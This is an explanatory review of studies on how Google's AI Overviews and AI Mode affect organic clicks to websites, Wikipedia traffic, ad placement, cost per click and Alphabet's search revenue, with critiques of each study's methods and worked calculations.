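The researchers recruited Americans in January 2026 through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use a desktop computer, with Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. The study's browser extension checked their recent browsing history to exclude people who used the computer mostly for paid surveys. Of the 3,710 people who started the first questionnaire, 1,065 entered the experiment.

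Software assigned participants at random to three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google's normal results, 374 had their overviews hidden, and the other 295 went to AI Mode whenever they searched. The extension recorded what everyone did for two weeks. Over 95% of people in the first two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure, so guesses about the study's purpose probably didn't affect their behavior.

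Google produced an overview for about 41% of searches. The extension recorded these cases even when it hid the overview, which allowed Agarwal and Sen to compare the same kind of search with and without one. These are the averages per search in their April draft:

| | Google produced an overview: shown | Google produced an overview: hidden | No overview: control group | No overview: hidden group |
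|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% | 50% | 47% |
| Clicks on advertisements | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The last two columns are a check on the method. When Google produced no overview for the extension to hide, the two groups behaved almost identically.

In the April draft, overviews reduced organic clicks by 38% and increased zero-click searches by 33%. The June revision, *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026), reported slightly larger effects of 39.8% and 34.5%. In that version, overviews lowered organic clicks from 0.62 to 0.37 per search and raised the share of zero-click searches from 54% to 73%. Organic clicks include clicks on the overview's own links, so the 39.8% drop already accounts for any visits websites gained from those links.

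Hiding overviews had no clear effect on how much people searched, so overviews didn't clearly make up for lost clicks by encouraging more searches. People in the control group made about 98 searches each over the two weeks. Hiding overviews gave websites about 7.6 more organic clicks per person from the affected searches. The 95% interval for that gain, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 3.6 to 11.5 clicks, so the loss is well established, but its size is too uncertain to state as precisely as "39.8%". Across all searches, overviews reduced organic clicks per person by roughly 13%.

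Hiding the overviews made no measurable difference to how satisfied people were with Google, how good they thought the information was, or how easily they found it. Both groups gave scores of about 4 out of 5. Agarwal warned in an interview with Seufert, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that people might forget a small convenience by the time they answered a survey two weeks later. But the survey would probably have picked up a big improvement, since people in the AI Mode group rated their experience about a point lower.

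AI Mode users also made fewer organic clicks, 0.36 per search compared with 0.53 in the control group. But many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or found a way round it, so those who remained may not be typical.

Agarwal and Sen registered their main outcomes before the results came in, which makes it less likely that they picked the most striking ones afterwards. They had fewer participants than the planned 1,500 or so, but this matters little for the main result, because they estimated in their registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks. When they swapped the two main groups after the first two weeks, hiding overviews again increased clicks.

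The experiment didn't include phones, and people who agree to let researchers track their browsing may not search like everyone else. The experiment also lasted only a few weeks, which is too short to show whether people learn to scroll past overviews or come to rely on them more.

### Kinds of search and places on the page

The June revision also breaks down the results by type of search, according to PPC Land. For informational searches (71% of the total), hiding the overview gave websites 0.26 more clicks per affected search. For navigational (18%) and transactional (12%) searches, the effect wasn't distinguishable from zero, but these groups were small, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

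The experiment had no separate category for commercial searches. A search like "keurig vs nespresso" could have counted as informational, because the searcher wants to learn something, or as transactional, because a purchase may follow. It therefore provides no direct estimate for searches like those in Semrush's panel.

The overview's position seems to matter. More than 87% of overviews were at the very top of the page, and nearly all the lost clicks came from those searches. In the April draft, people made an average of 0.32 organic clicks per search with an overview at the top and 0.60 when the extension hid it. Agarwal and Sen describe this as an 88% increase from hiding the overview, equivalent to a 47% loss from showing it. For overviews lower down, the averages were 0.68 with the overview shown and 0.69 with it hidden.

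The top-ranked link lost the most clicks. It got 0.23 clicks per search without an overview above it and 0.12 with one. A small site far down the page had few clicks to lose.

Moving every overview down the page might not save all those clicks, though, because Google chose the positions and may put an overview below the first link when that link is obviously what the person wants. Still, the result suggests that the overviews Google added to brand searches in autumn 2026 could reduce clicks on companies' links by less than one would expect from their number, since many appeared below the company's own link.

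The loss was also larger among people over 37 and among those comfortable using AI tools. Hiding overviews gave websites about 0.32 extra clicks per affected search from the older half of participants, compared with 0.18 from the younger half.

### Pew's record of ordinary browsing

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports on 900 American adults who agreed to let software record their browsing. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 18% produced an overview. When a page had an overview, people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits and a link inside the overview on 1%. When it had no overview, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to a page with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to a page without one.

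Pew recorded which pages people visited but not what Google had shown them, so it ran the searches again in April to see which ones produced an overview. It did this between the 7th and the 17th according to the original report, or on the 10th and 11th according to a later paper by the same team. Some searches will have gained or lost an overview since people first ran them, so Pew must have misclassified some. If those errors were unrelated to whether people clicked, they made searches with and without overviews look more alike than they were, and the true gap in clicks was wider.

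The delay also affects Pew's click counts. Pew counted a click when the next page a person visited matched a link on the April results page. If someone had clicked a link that was gone by April, Pew recorded them as leaving Google for another site. This may partly explain why its click rates are so low. In Agarwal and Sen's control group, half of the searches without an overview led to an organic click, more than three times Pew's 15%.

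The relative difference is more useful. In Pew's data, the click rate was 47% lower for searches with an AI summary (8% versus 15%). In the experiment, the share of searches with at least one organic click fell 41%, from 46% to 27%. Two quite different methods found gaps of similar size, although Pew's may partly reflect differences between the searches themselves.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, by the Pew team, uses a model that adjusts for the length of a search, whether it is a question, and whether it includes both a noun and a verb. The model also allows for some people clicking more than others. After these adjustments, the odds of a click were still roughly half as high when an overview appeared. But adjusting for grammar can't account for how long an answer a search needs. "Capital of Peru" and "small business accounting" are both three words long,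 but only the first can be answered in one line. The Pew team doesn't claim that overviews caused the gap in clicks.

Google told MediaPost that Pew's study had a "flawed methodology" and used searches that didn't represent Google's traffic. Pew's delay in collecting the results pages is a real flaw. The complaint about the searches is weaker, because they came from a panel recruited by randomly selecting postal addresses, and Google published no click rates of its own for comparison.

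### Wikipedia in English and other languages

Wikipedia publishes its traffic figures, so researchers can study what happened to a large website when Google introduced AI Overviews. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) originally estimated that English articles had lost about 15% of their traffic. That figure has spread widely, but the revised version of the study estimates a loss of about 5%.

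The first version compared traffic to 52,262 English articles with traffic to the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. Google began testing overviews in the United States on 22 March 2024 and didn't expand them to the main countries where people speak the other languages until 15 August. If something else had reduced interest in an article, such as the end of a football tournament, traffic should have fallen in every language, so any extra fall in English could be due to overviews. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

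The 15% depends on subtracting numbers of views rather than percentages. On average, an English article went from 1,458 views a day before the test to 1,216 afterwards, a fall of 242. An article in one of the other languages went from about 153 to 133. Because the other articles had so few views to begin with, they could lose a similar percentage and still barely affect the subtraction. The English articles kept 83.4% of their views and the others kept 86.5%, so the two ways of comparing them give very different results:

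$$\frac{242-21}{1458}\approx 15\%, \qquad 1-\frac{0.834}{0.865}\approx 3.6\%.$$

The second calculation is only a rough check based on the study's published averages, but it is the more sensible comparison because an article with 153 readers a day can't lose 242 of them.

The revised version compares percentages, uses German and French articles instead, and counts only visits that came directly from search engines. After overviews became standard in the United States in May 2024, search traffic to English articles fell 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French. The average of the two corresponds to about 100 million fewer visits a month. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also tested for an imaginary launch in March 2024 and found no significant effect, so English traffic doesn't seem to have been falling already.

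The estimated loss still depends heavily on the comparison language. Compared with Japanese articles over a shorter period, English articles lost 16.53%. The German and French comparisons are probably better, since those readers are more like English-speaking ones and the two results agree. None of the comparisons can rule out another cause that affected English readers more, such as a faster move to chatbots. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the study's measure of search referrals.

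The experiment's 39.8% is the loss on searches with an overview, while Wikipedia's 5% is the loss across all search visits to English articles, including those from countries that didn't have overviews and from searches that didn't produce one. Both could be right if about 13% of the search visits English Wikipedia would otherwise have received came from searches with an overview (5.14% divided by 39.8%). That share seems plausible for 2024, though nobody has measured it.

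### Semrush's opposite result

Semrush's *AI Overviews Study* (2025) found that people clicked slightly more after overviews appeared. Using browsing data from its subsidiary Datos, Semrush looked at keywords that had no overview in May 2025 but had one in October. The zero-click rate, or the share of searches where people clicked nothing, fell from 33.75% to 31.53%.

Comparing the same keywords over time removes one big problem, since an easy factual question is just as easy in October as in May. But Semrush published no figures for similar keywords that never gained an overview, so there is no way to tell what would have happened without the overviews. People searching for a product may be more serious about buying in October than in May, and Google often changes other parts of the results page.

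Those other changes would have needed to be large. If overviews raised the zero-click rate by 34.5%, as in the experiment, the rate without overviews would have had to fall from 33.75% to about 23% in five months.

The type of keyword may be a better explanation. During 2025, Google was adding overviews to many more navigational and transactional searches, and Agarwal and Sen found no clear effect for those types. Someone who wants their bank's login page will click through to it whatever Google writes above the link. If Semrush's keywords included many such searches, overviews could have had little effect on them while still reducing clicks on informational searches. This is a guess, because Semrush doesn't break the result down by intent.

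The result is good evidence that an overview doesn't always visibly increase zero-click searches, but not that overviews increase clicks.

### Click rates for 53 brands

Seer Interactive measured click-through rate, or how often people clicked a brand's link when it appeared in Google's results. These rates are much lower than the share of searches that lead to a click on any link, because a results page has many links.

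| Month | Queries with an overview | Queries without one |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3.19% | 2.75% |
| December 2025 | 1.31% | 3.16% |
| February 2026 | 2.36% | 3.82% |

Queries with an overview had the higher rate in January 2025, probably because Seer checked for overviews once, near the end of the period, and applied the result to every earlier month. Many queries in the first column wouldn't have had an overview yet in January.

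This makes the table more like a before-and-after comparison than it seems. From January 2025 to February 2026, the rate fell by 26% for queries that ended up with an overview and rose by 39% for the rest, so the first group's rate fell by about 47% relative to the others. But Google didn't add overviews at random, and Seer suspects that the queries left without them are increasingly the ones where people want to visit a website.

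For informational queries in 2025, the average click-through rate was 3.35% with no overview, 2.07% when an overview cited the brand, and 0.94% when it cited only others. Seer highlights that the rate was 120% higher for cited brands than for uncited ones. Much of that gap comes from one client, which accounted for 47% of the uncited appearances and had a rate of 0.20%. Without that client, the uncited rate is about 1.61%, and the gap shrinks to about 29% if the cited rate stays the same. Citation may not cause the remaining gap either, since well-known brands are more likely both to be cited and to be clicked.

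A click-through rate can also fall without a loss of visitors. In October 2025, the rate for cited brands halved from 2.52% to 1.21%, but clicks rose slightly, from 398,798 to 400,271, because the brands' links appeared on about twice as many overview pages.

On transactional queries where the overview didn't cite the brand, the rate fell from 4.17% in January 2025 to 2.15% in December, then recovered to 4.21% by February. The drop disappeared within two months, so it could easily be seasonal, perhaps because of Christmas shopping.

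Seer found too few overviews on commercial queries to publish click rates for them. But it found that clicks on commercial queries without an overview fell during 2025, so something other than overviews was also reducing clicks to brands. Overviews may therefore not account for all the visitors a shop has lost from product searches.

The commercial label can also mislead here. Seer sorts queries by what else is on the results page, and a query counts as commercial if Google shows, for example, a "Popular Products" box. Its informational group includes "X vs Y" comparisons. The informational click rates may therefore be more relevant than the commercial ones for searches like those in Semrush's panel.

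Ahrefs has also compared click rates with and without overviews. According to PPC Land, Ahrefs found in April 2025 that the top-ranking page got 34.5% fewer clicks when an overview appeared, and in February 2026 that the difference had grown to 58%. These figures are also correlations, and they apply only to the top link, which lost the most clicks in the experiment.

### Google's reply

Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total organic clicks from Google to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year. She said Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits where the person doesn't quickly go back to the results. She wrote that some people get a quick answer and stop there, while others use the overview as a starting point and click to learn more.

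Reid gave no figures in that post, and Search Engine Journal notes that she gave no supporting data when she repeated the argument in two later interviews. In July 2026 another Google executive, Nick Fox, said that AI features in Search were sending websites billions of clicks a week. Without the number of searches that produced them, the total can't show whether people click more or less than they used to.

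Total traffic can stay stable even if clicks per search fall a lot. If overviews reduce clicks by 13%, about 15% more searches would make up for the loss, and Google searches may well have grown that much. The experiment provides no evidence that overviews themselves caused any such growth, but two weeks is a short time for people to develop new habits.

The experiment tests the claim about quality more directly. Agarwal and Sen measured how often people used the back button, how often they left a site within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. None of these differed meaningfully between people who saw overviews and people who didn't.

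If overviews had mostly removed worthless visits, the difference should have been easy to see. Suppose 20% of the visits that still happen when an overview appears end within ten seconds, and 60% of the visits it prevents would have done so. The prevented visits make up about 40% of all visits when the overview is hidden, so 36% of visits in the group with hidden overviews would end within ten seconds, compared with 20% in the group that saw them.

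Google could still be right about some other kind of quality. Sen told Seufert that the extension couldn't detect purchases and that the study had too few participants to examine particular groups of searchers. Agarwal and Sen also found that links inside overviews supplied only about 8% of clicks, too few to judge the quality of those visits separately.

Google's Search Console has reported clicks from AI features to website owners since early December 2026, according to Wilson-Beales (2026) in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*. Google says that half of the sites that appear in those features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Most of the sites Wilson-Beales checked had a lower rate there, though he doesn't present them as a representative sample. Even a high rate wouldn't show how many people would have visited without the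 overview.

### If the loss applied to product searches

The experiment and Semrush's coverage figures can be combined to give a rough idea of what is at stake for sites that depend on product searches. Let $c$ be the share of searches with an overview and $L$ the share of organic clicks that an overview removes. If there would be $k$ clicks per search without any overviews, the average with them is $k(1-cL)$. Using $L = 0.398$ and the panel's rise in coverage from 45.75% to 88%, the change in clicks is

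$$\frac{1-0.88\times 0.398}{1-0.4575\times 0.398}-1=\frac{0.650}{0.818}-1\approx -21\%.$$

On these assumptions, a group of sites that received 1,000 organic clicks from such searches in September 2025 would have received about 790 in August 2026. The same calculation gives a loss of about 27% for review keywords, where coverage rose most, and of 12% for brand comparisons, many of which already had overviews.

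Nobody has tested whether product searches actually lost 21% of their clicks. The biggest assumption is that an overview removes the same share of clicks from a commercial search as from the average search in the experiment. The result changes a lot if that is wrong:

| Share of organic clicks an overview removes | Change in clicks as coverage rises from 45.75% to 88% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 20% | −9% |
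| 39.8% | −21% |
| 58% | −33% |

A shopper comparing two coffee machines may still click through to see photographs, prices and a second opinion. The loss of clicks would then be smaller, nearer the top of the table. But comparisons resemble the informational searches for which the experiment found a clear effect, and the shopper might stop searching if the overview recommends one machine. The 58% in the last row is Ahrefs' figure for top-ranking pages, so it is probably too high for all organic clicks.

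The calculation also treats every keyword as equally popular, because Semrush's 45.75% and 88% are shares of keywords rather than searches. It assumes that people searched just as often in both months and that overviews had the same effect in August 2026 as in the previous winter. It also assumes that keywords with and without overviews would otherwise attract the same number of clicks. That was roughly true across all searches in the experiment, which averaged 0.61 clicks when the extension hid an overview and 0.66 when there was none to hide, but it may not be true of product searches.

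## Evidence from advertising

Google earns nothing when someone clicks an unpaid link, so a lost organic click directly hurts only the website. But Google loses money if an overview keeps people from clicking ads. A bank that wants to appear for "best credit union for car loan" bids for the phrase and pays Google whenever someone clicks its ad. These payments are part of the revenue line "Google Search and other", which came to $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That was about half the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

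AdExchanger's *Google shakes off its troubles and outperforms on revenue yet again* points out that many searches have no advertisements because advertisers see no commercial value in them. Google's search advertising revenue comes from the other searches, and people comparing products before they buy are an obvious target for advertisers. An overview might answer a shopper's question before they click an advertisement, but it also gives Google another place to sell one. Hiding overviews made no difference to advertisement clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, but there were too few such clicks to establish whether the same is true for commercial keywords.

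### Where the advertisements go

*Ads in Google AI Overviews*, a guide by the advertising-software vendor Ryze, reports that as of early 2026 Google was placing advertisements above and below overviews in more than 200 markets, and inside them in 13 countries, including the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria. Google may have added countries since. Advertisers don't sign up for these positions separately, because their existing search and shopping campaigns are eligible.

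Advertisements inside an overview could be valuable to Google because they can appear on searches that aren't about buying anything. In Ryze's example, Google shows advertisements for pool vacuum cleaners on a non-commercial search because it infers that the searcher may need one.

Ads in AI Overviews were still uncommon in the spring of 2026, at least on trending searches. Xu and colleagues found none in the 7,583 overviews they collected in the United States.

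AI Mode has its own advertisements. Google tested them in the United States first and extended them worldwide at the end of October 2026, according to a report in The Register quoted in Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026).

### Overviews and advertisements on the same page

In their July 2026 study, Yudina and Skopec found that advertisements and AI Overviews appeared together about twice as often as a year before. Semrush's earlier research had found a 394% increase in this overlap towards the end of 2025, with a jump in September that lasted through the Christmas shopping season. The overlap then shrank in early 2026. Advertisers spend more before Christmas, so some of the autumn increase may have come from extra advertisements rather than extra overviews. The doubling is the better figure because comparing the same time of year avoids most of that problem.

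Yudina and Skopec take the doubling as a sign that Google sees value in showing overviews where advertisers pay for clicks. The overlap could also have doubled without any such plan, if advertisements stayed on the same pages while the share of those pages with an overview rose from 15% to 30%. Either way, Google wasn't keeping overviews off pages with advertisements.

In the trending-search crawl, Xu and colleagues found at least one advertisement on 164 of the 7,583 pages with an overview (2.16%), and 39 pages had one above the overview. This is consistent with Semrush's result, which is a growth rate and could start from any level. The 2.16% is low mainly because few of the searches were commercial. More than a third of the overviews were about sport, and only 23 were about shopping. Even if all 23 shopping pages had carried an advertisement, the overall rate would have been at most 2.5%.

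The rate varied by subject. It was 1.5% for sport (42 of 2,782 pages), 3.9% for business and finance (34 of 880) and 8.0% for politics (13 of 162). The rate for politics may have been higher because of campaign advertising in an election year.

Xu and colleagues conclude that overviews add to Google's advertising space rather than replacing it. Their data can't establish this, because they recorded advertisements only on pages that had an overview. Without a count from similar pages that had no overview, they can't tell whether overviews raised or lowered the 2.16% figure.

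### The price of a click

Yudina and Skopec also compared the average cost per click of keywords with and without an overview. They give dollar figures for two industries.

| Industry | With an overview | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and education | $5.02 | $1.51 |
| Finance | $4.84 | $2.14 |

In the study, keywords with an overview were cheaper in six of the ten industries: internet and telecom, games, hobbies and leisure, food and drink, news, and sports. They were more expensive in at most four: the two in the table, travel, and computers and electronics. This contradicts one of the study's main takeaways, that keywords with an overview cost more "across most industries".

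The study also found that, in nearly every industry, overviews were most common in the highest of its four price tiers, which covers roughly the top quarter of the price range. This can be true even where keywords with an overview are cheaper on average, if overviews are also fairly common on the cheapest keywords and rare in between.

Advertisers bid according to what a customer is worth to them, and a new borrower is worth a lot to a bank. Borrowers also tend to compare products first, which is when Google tends to show an overview. A search can therefore be expensive to advertise on and have an overview without either causing the other, so the table is not evidence that overviews raise prices.

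Suppose, for illustration, that there are just two kinds of finance keyword. Product research costs $6 a click and everything else costs $1, whether or not there is an overview. If research phrases make up 77% of the keywords with an overview and 23% of those without one, the two averages are

$$0.77\times 6+0.23\times 1=4.85, \qquad 0.23\times 6+0.77\times 1=2.15.$$

These are within a cent of Semrush's figures, although overviews have no effect on prices in the example.

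The six industries where the order reversed also fit this explanation. In games, for instance, the expensive phrases may come from people about to buy, while overviews appear mostly on cheap phrases about how to play. If overviews themselves raised prices a lot, you'd expect to see the effect in more than four industries.

Overviews could still raise or lower advertising prices. A shop that loses organic clicks may start buying advertisements, which would push bids up. Or advertisers may decide that too few people see their advertisements and spend the money elsewhere. *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a marketer, Marshall Evans, who cut search advertising from $2,000 a month to $500 and moved the money to places such as Reddit, though he did so for only one client.

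A better test would follow the same keywords before and after they gained an overview, and compare them with similar keywords that never did. Semrush may well have the data for this. Advertisers can't easily do it from their own accounts, because Google Ads doesn't show them which of their paid searches triggered an overview. Hannah Pedri, who runs paid search at Semrush, makes this complaint in the July study and recommends Semrush's own tool as a partial remedy.

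### Fewer Shopping advertisements, more clicks on each

Shopping advertisements are product listings with a photograph and a price. In September 2026, Mike Ryan of the advertising company Smarter Ecommerce published data on about 175 billion impressions, or individual showings, of these advertisements. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Shopping Ads Have A Reverse Crocodile Effect With AI Overviews* reports that median impressions fell 24%, from roughly 1.85 million in mid-2025 to 1.4 million a year later.

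By contrast, the median click rate across hundreds of advertisers' accounts rose from 1.20% to nearly 1.55%, according to Fernandez (2026) in *Shopping ads under AI Overviews*. That is a rise of about 29%, though Fernandez puts it at about 20%. Optmyzr, another advertising-software company, separately measured a rise of 17%.

The two changes almost cancel out. Multiplying the medians gives about 22,200 clicks for a typical account in 2025 and 21,700 in 2026. This is a rough check, since the account with the median impressions may not have the median click rate. Ryan attributes the changes to Google showing the advertisements less often on searches where people are less likely to buy, and showing an overview instead. The click rate then rises because the impressions least likely to lead to clicks are gone, without anyone clicking more.

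That can be the full explanation only if the lost impressions had produced almost no clicks. An account that lost 450,000 impressions and only 500 clicks was getting a click on about 0.1% of those impressions, less than a tenth of its usual rate. People who were only browsing might click that rarely, but the rate is low enough to suggest that something else changed too, such as the design of the advertisements or the amount of competition. Fernandez rightly points out that the data show only a correlation over 12 months. The data also cover Shopping advertisements in general, and don't compare pages with and without an overview.

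Seer Interactive's figures for paid clicks cover searches with an overview. The marketing company Pixis reports that the click rate on advertisements in these searches fell from 19.70% in June 2024 to 6.34% in September 2025, then began to recover in 2026. In July 2025 alone, it fell from roughly 11% to 3.26%. Overviews are an unlikely cause of such a sudden drop. The sample had only 1.1 million paid impressions over the whole period, or about 70,000 a month, so a change in one large campaign could have moved the average.

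Search Engine Roundtable's *Data* (2026) describes an analysis by the search consultant Aleyda Solis in which the share of clicks going to advertisements rose on some ecommerce searches, while the share going to organic (unpaid) links fell. The article calls this a massive increase in clicks on advertisements, but a share can grow without any extra clicks. If a group of searches produces 60 organic clicks and 10 paid ones, advertisements have 14% of the total. If organic clicks then fall to 36 and paid clicks stay at 10, advertisements have 22%.

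### Alphabet's third quarter

Alphabet doesn't break out what it earns from pages with an AI Overview, so its results show only how search advertising is doing as a whole. Search revenue is still growing, but more slowly. It rose 19% in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Q1 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). Pichai told investors in July that it rose 17% in the second quarter. In the third quarter it rose 12%.

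According to Alphabet's quarterly filing, people clicked 8% more ads in the third quarter than a year earlier, and the average cost per click rose 4% (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Together these account for the 12% increase, since 1.08 × 1.04 is 1.12. Over the first nine months, clicks rose 11% and the cost per click also rose 4%, so the third-quarter slowdown came from clicks. The count includes clicks in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play as well as on results pages.

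On Alphabet's earnings call, chief business officer Philipp Schindler cited "lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode", The Register reported, meaning that Google makes less from a search there than from an ordinary one. Southern (2026), in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*, describes this as one of the reasons given for weaker search growth. AI Mode is a chat-style search that people enter separately, so the remark isn't evidence that AI Overviews on ordinary results pages reduce advertising revenue.

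Schindler also said that most AI Mode searches are incremental, meaning that people wouldn't otherwise have made them. Extra searches can't reduce revenue, even if they earn little. So if AI Mode is holding growth back, some of its searches must be replacing ordinary ones that would have earned more. Overviews may contribute indirectly, since the "Show more" button can lead people into AI Mode.

Xinhua reports that Pichai said searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years, but it gives no figure. If searches grew by more than 8%, people clicked fewer advertisements per search than a year earlier. Either AI Mode or growth in searches that never had advertisements could explain such a drop on its own.

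Landymore blames AI Overviews for damaging Google's advertising business and notes that search advertising fell below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. That drop in share has more to do with growth at Google Cloud, which rents out computing power. Cloud revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.71 billion. Without that growth, search advertising would have made up about 57% of Alphabet's revenue.

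Google also sells advertisements on other companies' websites and apps, and overviews could reduce this revenue by keeping people from visiting the websites. Xu and colleagues found display advertisements on at least 50.6% of the pages that overviews cited, or 59% excluding the social and video pages they didn't check. In the third quarter, impressions on Google's partner network fell 14%, and Rijo reports that AdSense, the part that serves websites, shrank while the part for apps grew. Fewer visits from search may be one cause, but the filing's figures don't separate websites that depend on Google from those that don't. The price per impression rose 14%, which made up for most of the loss.
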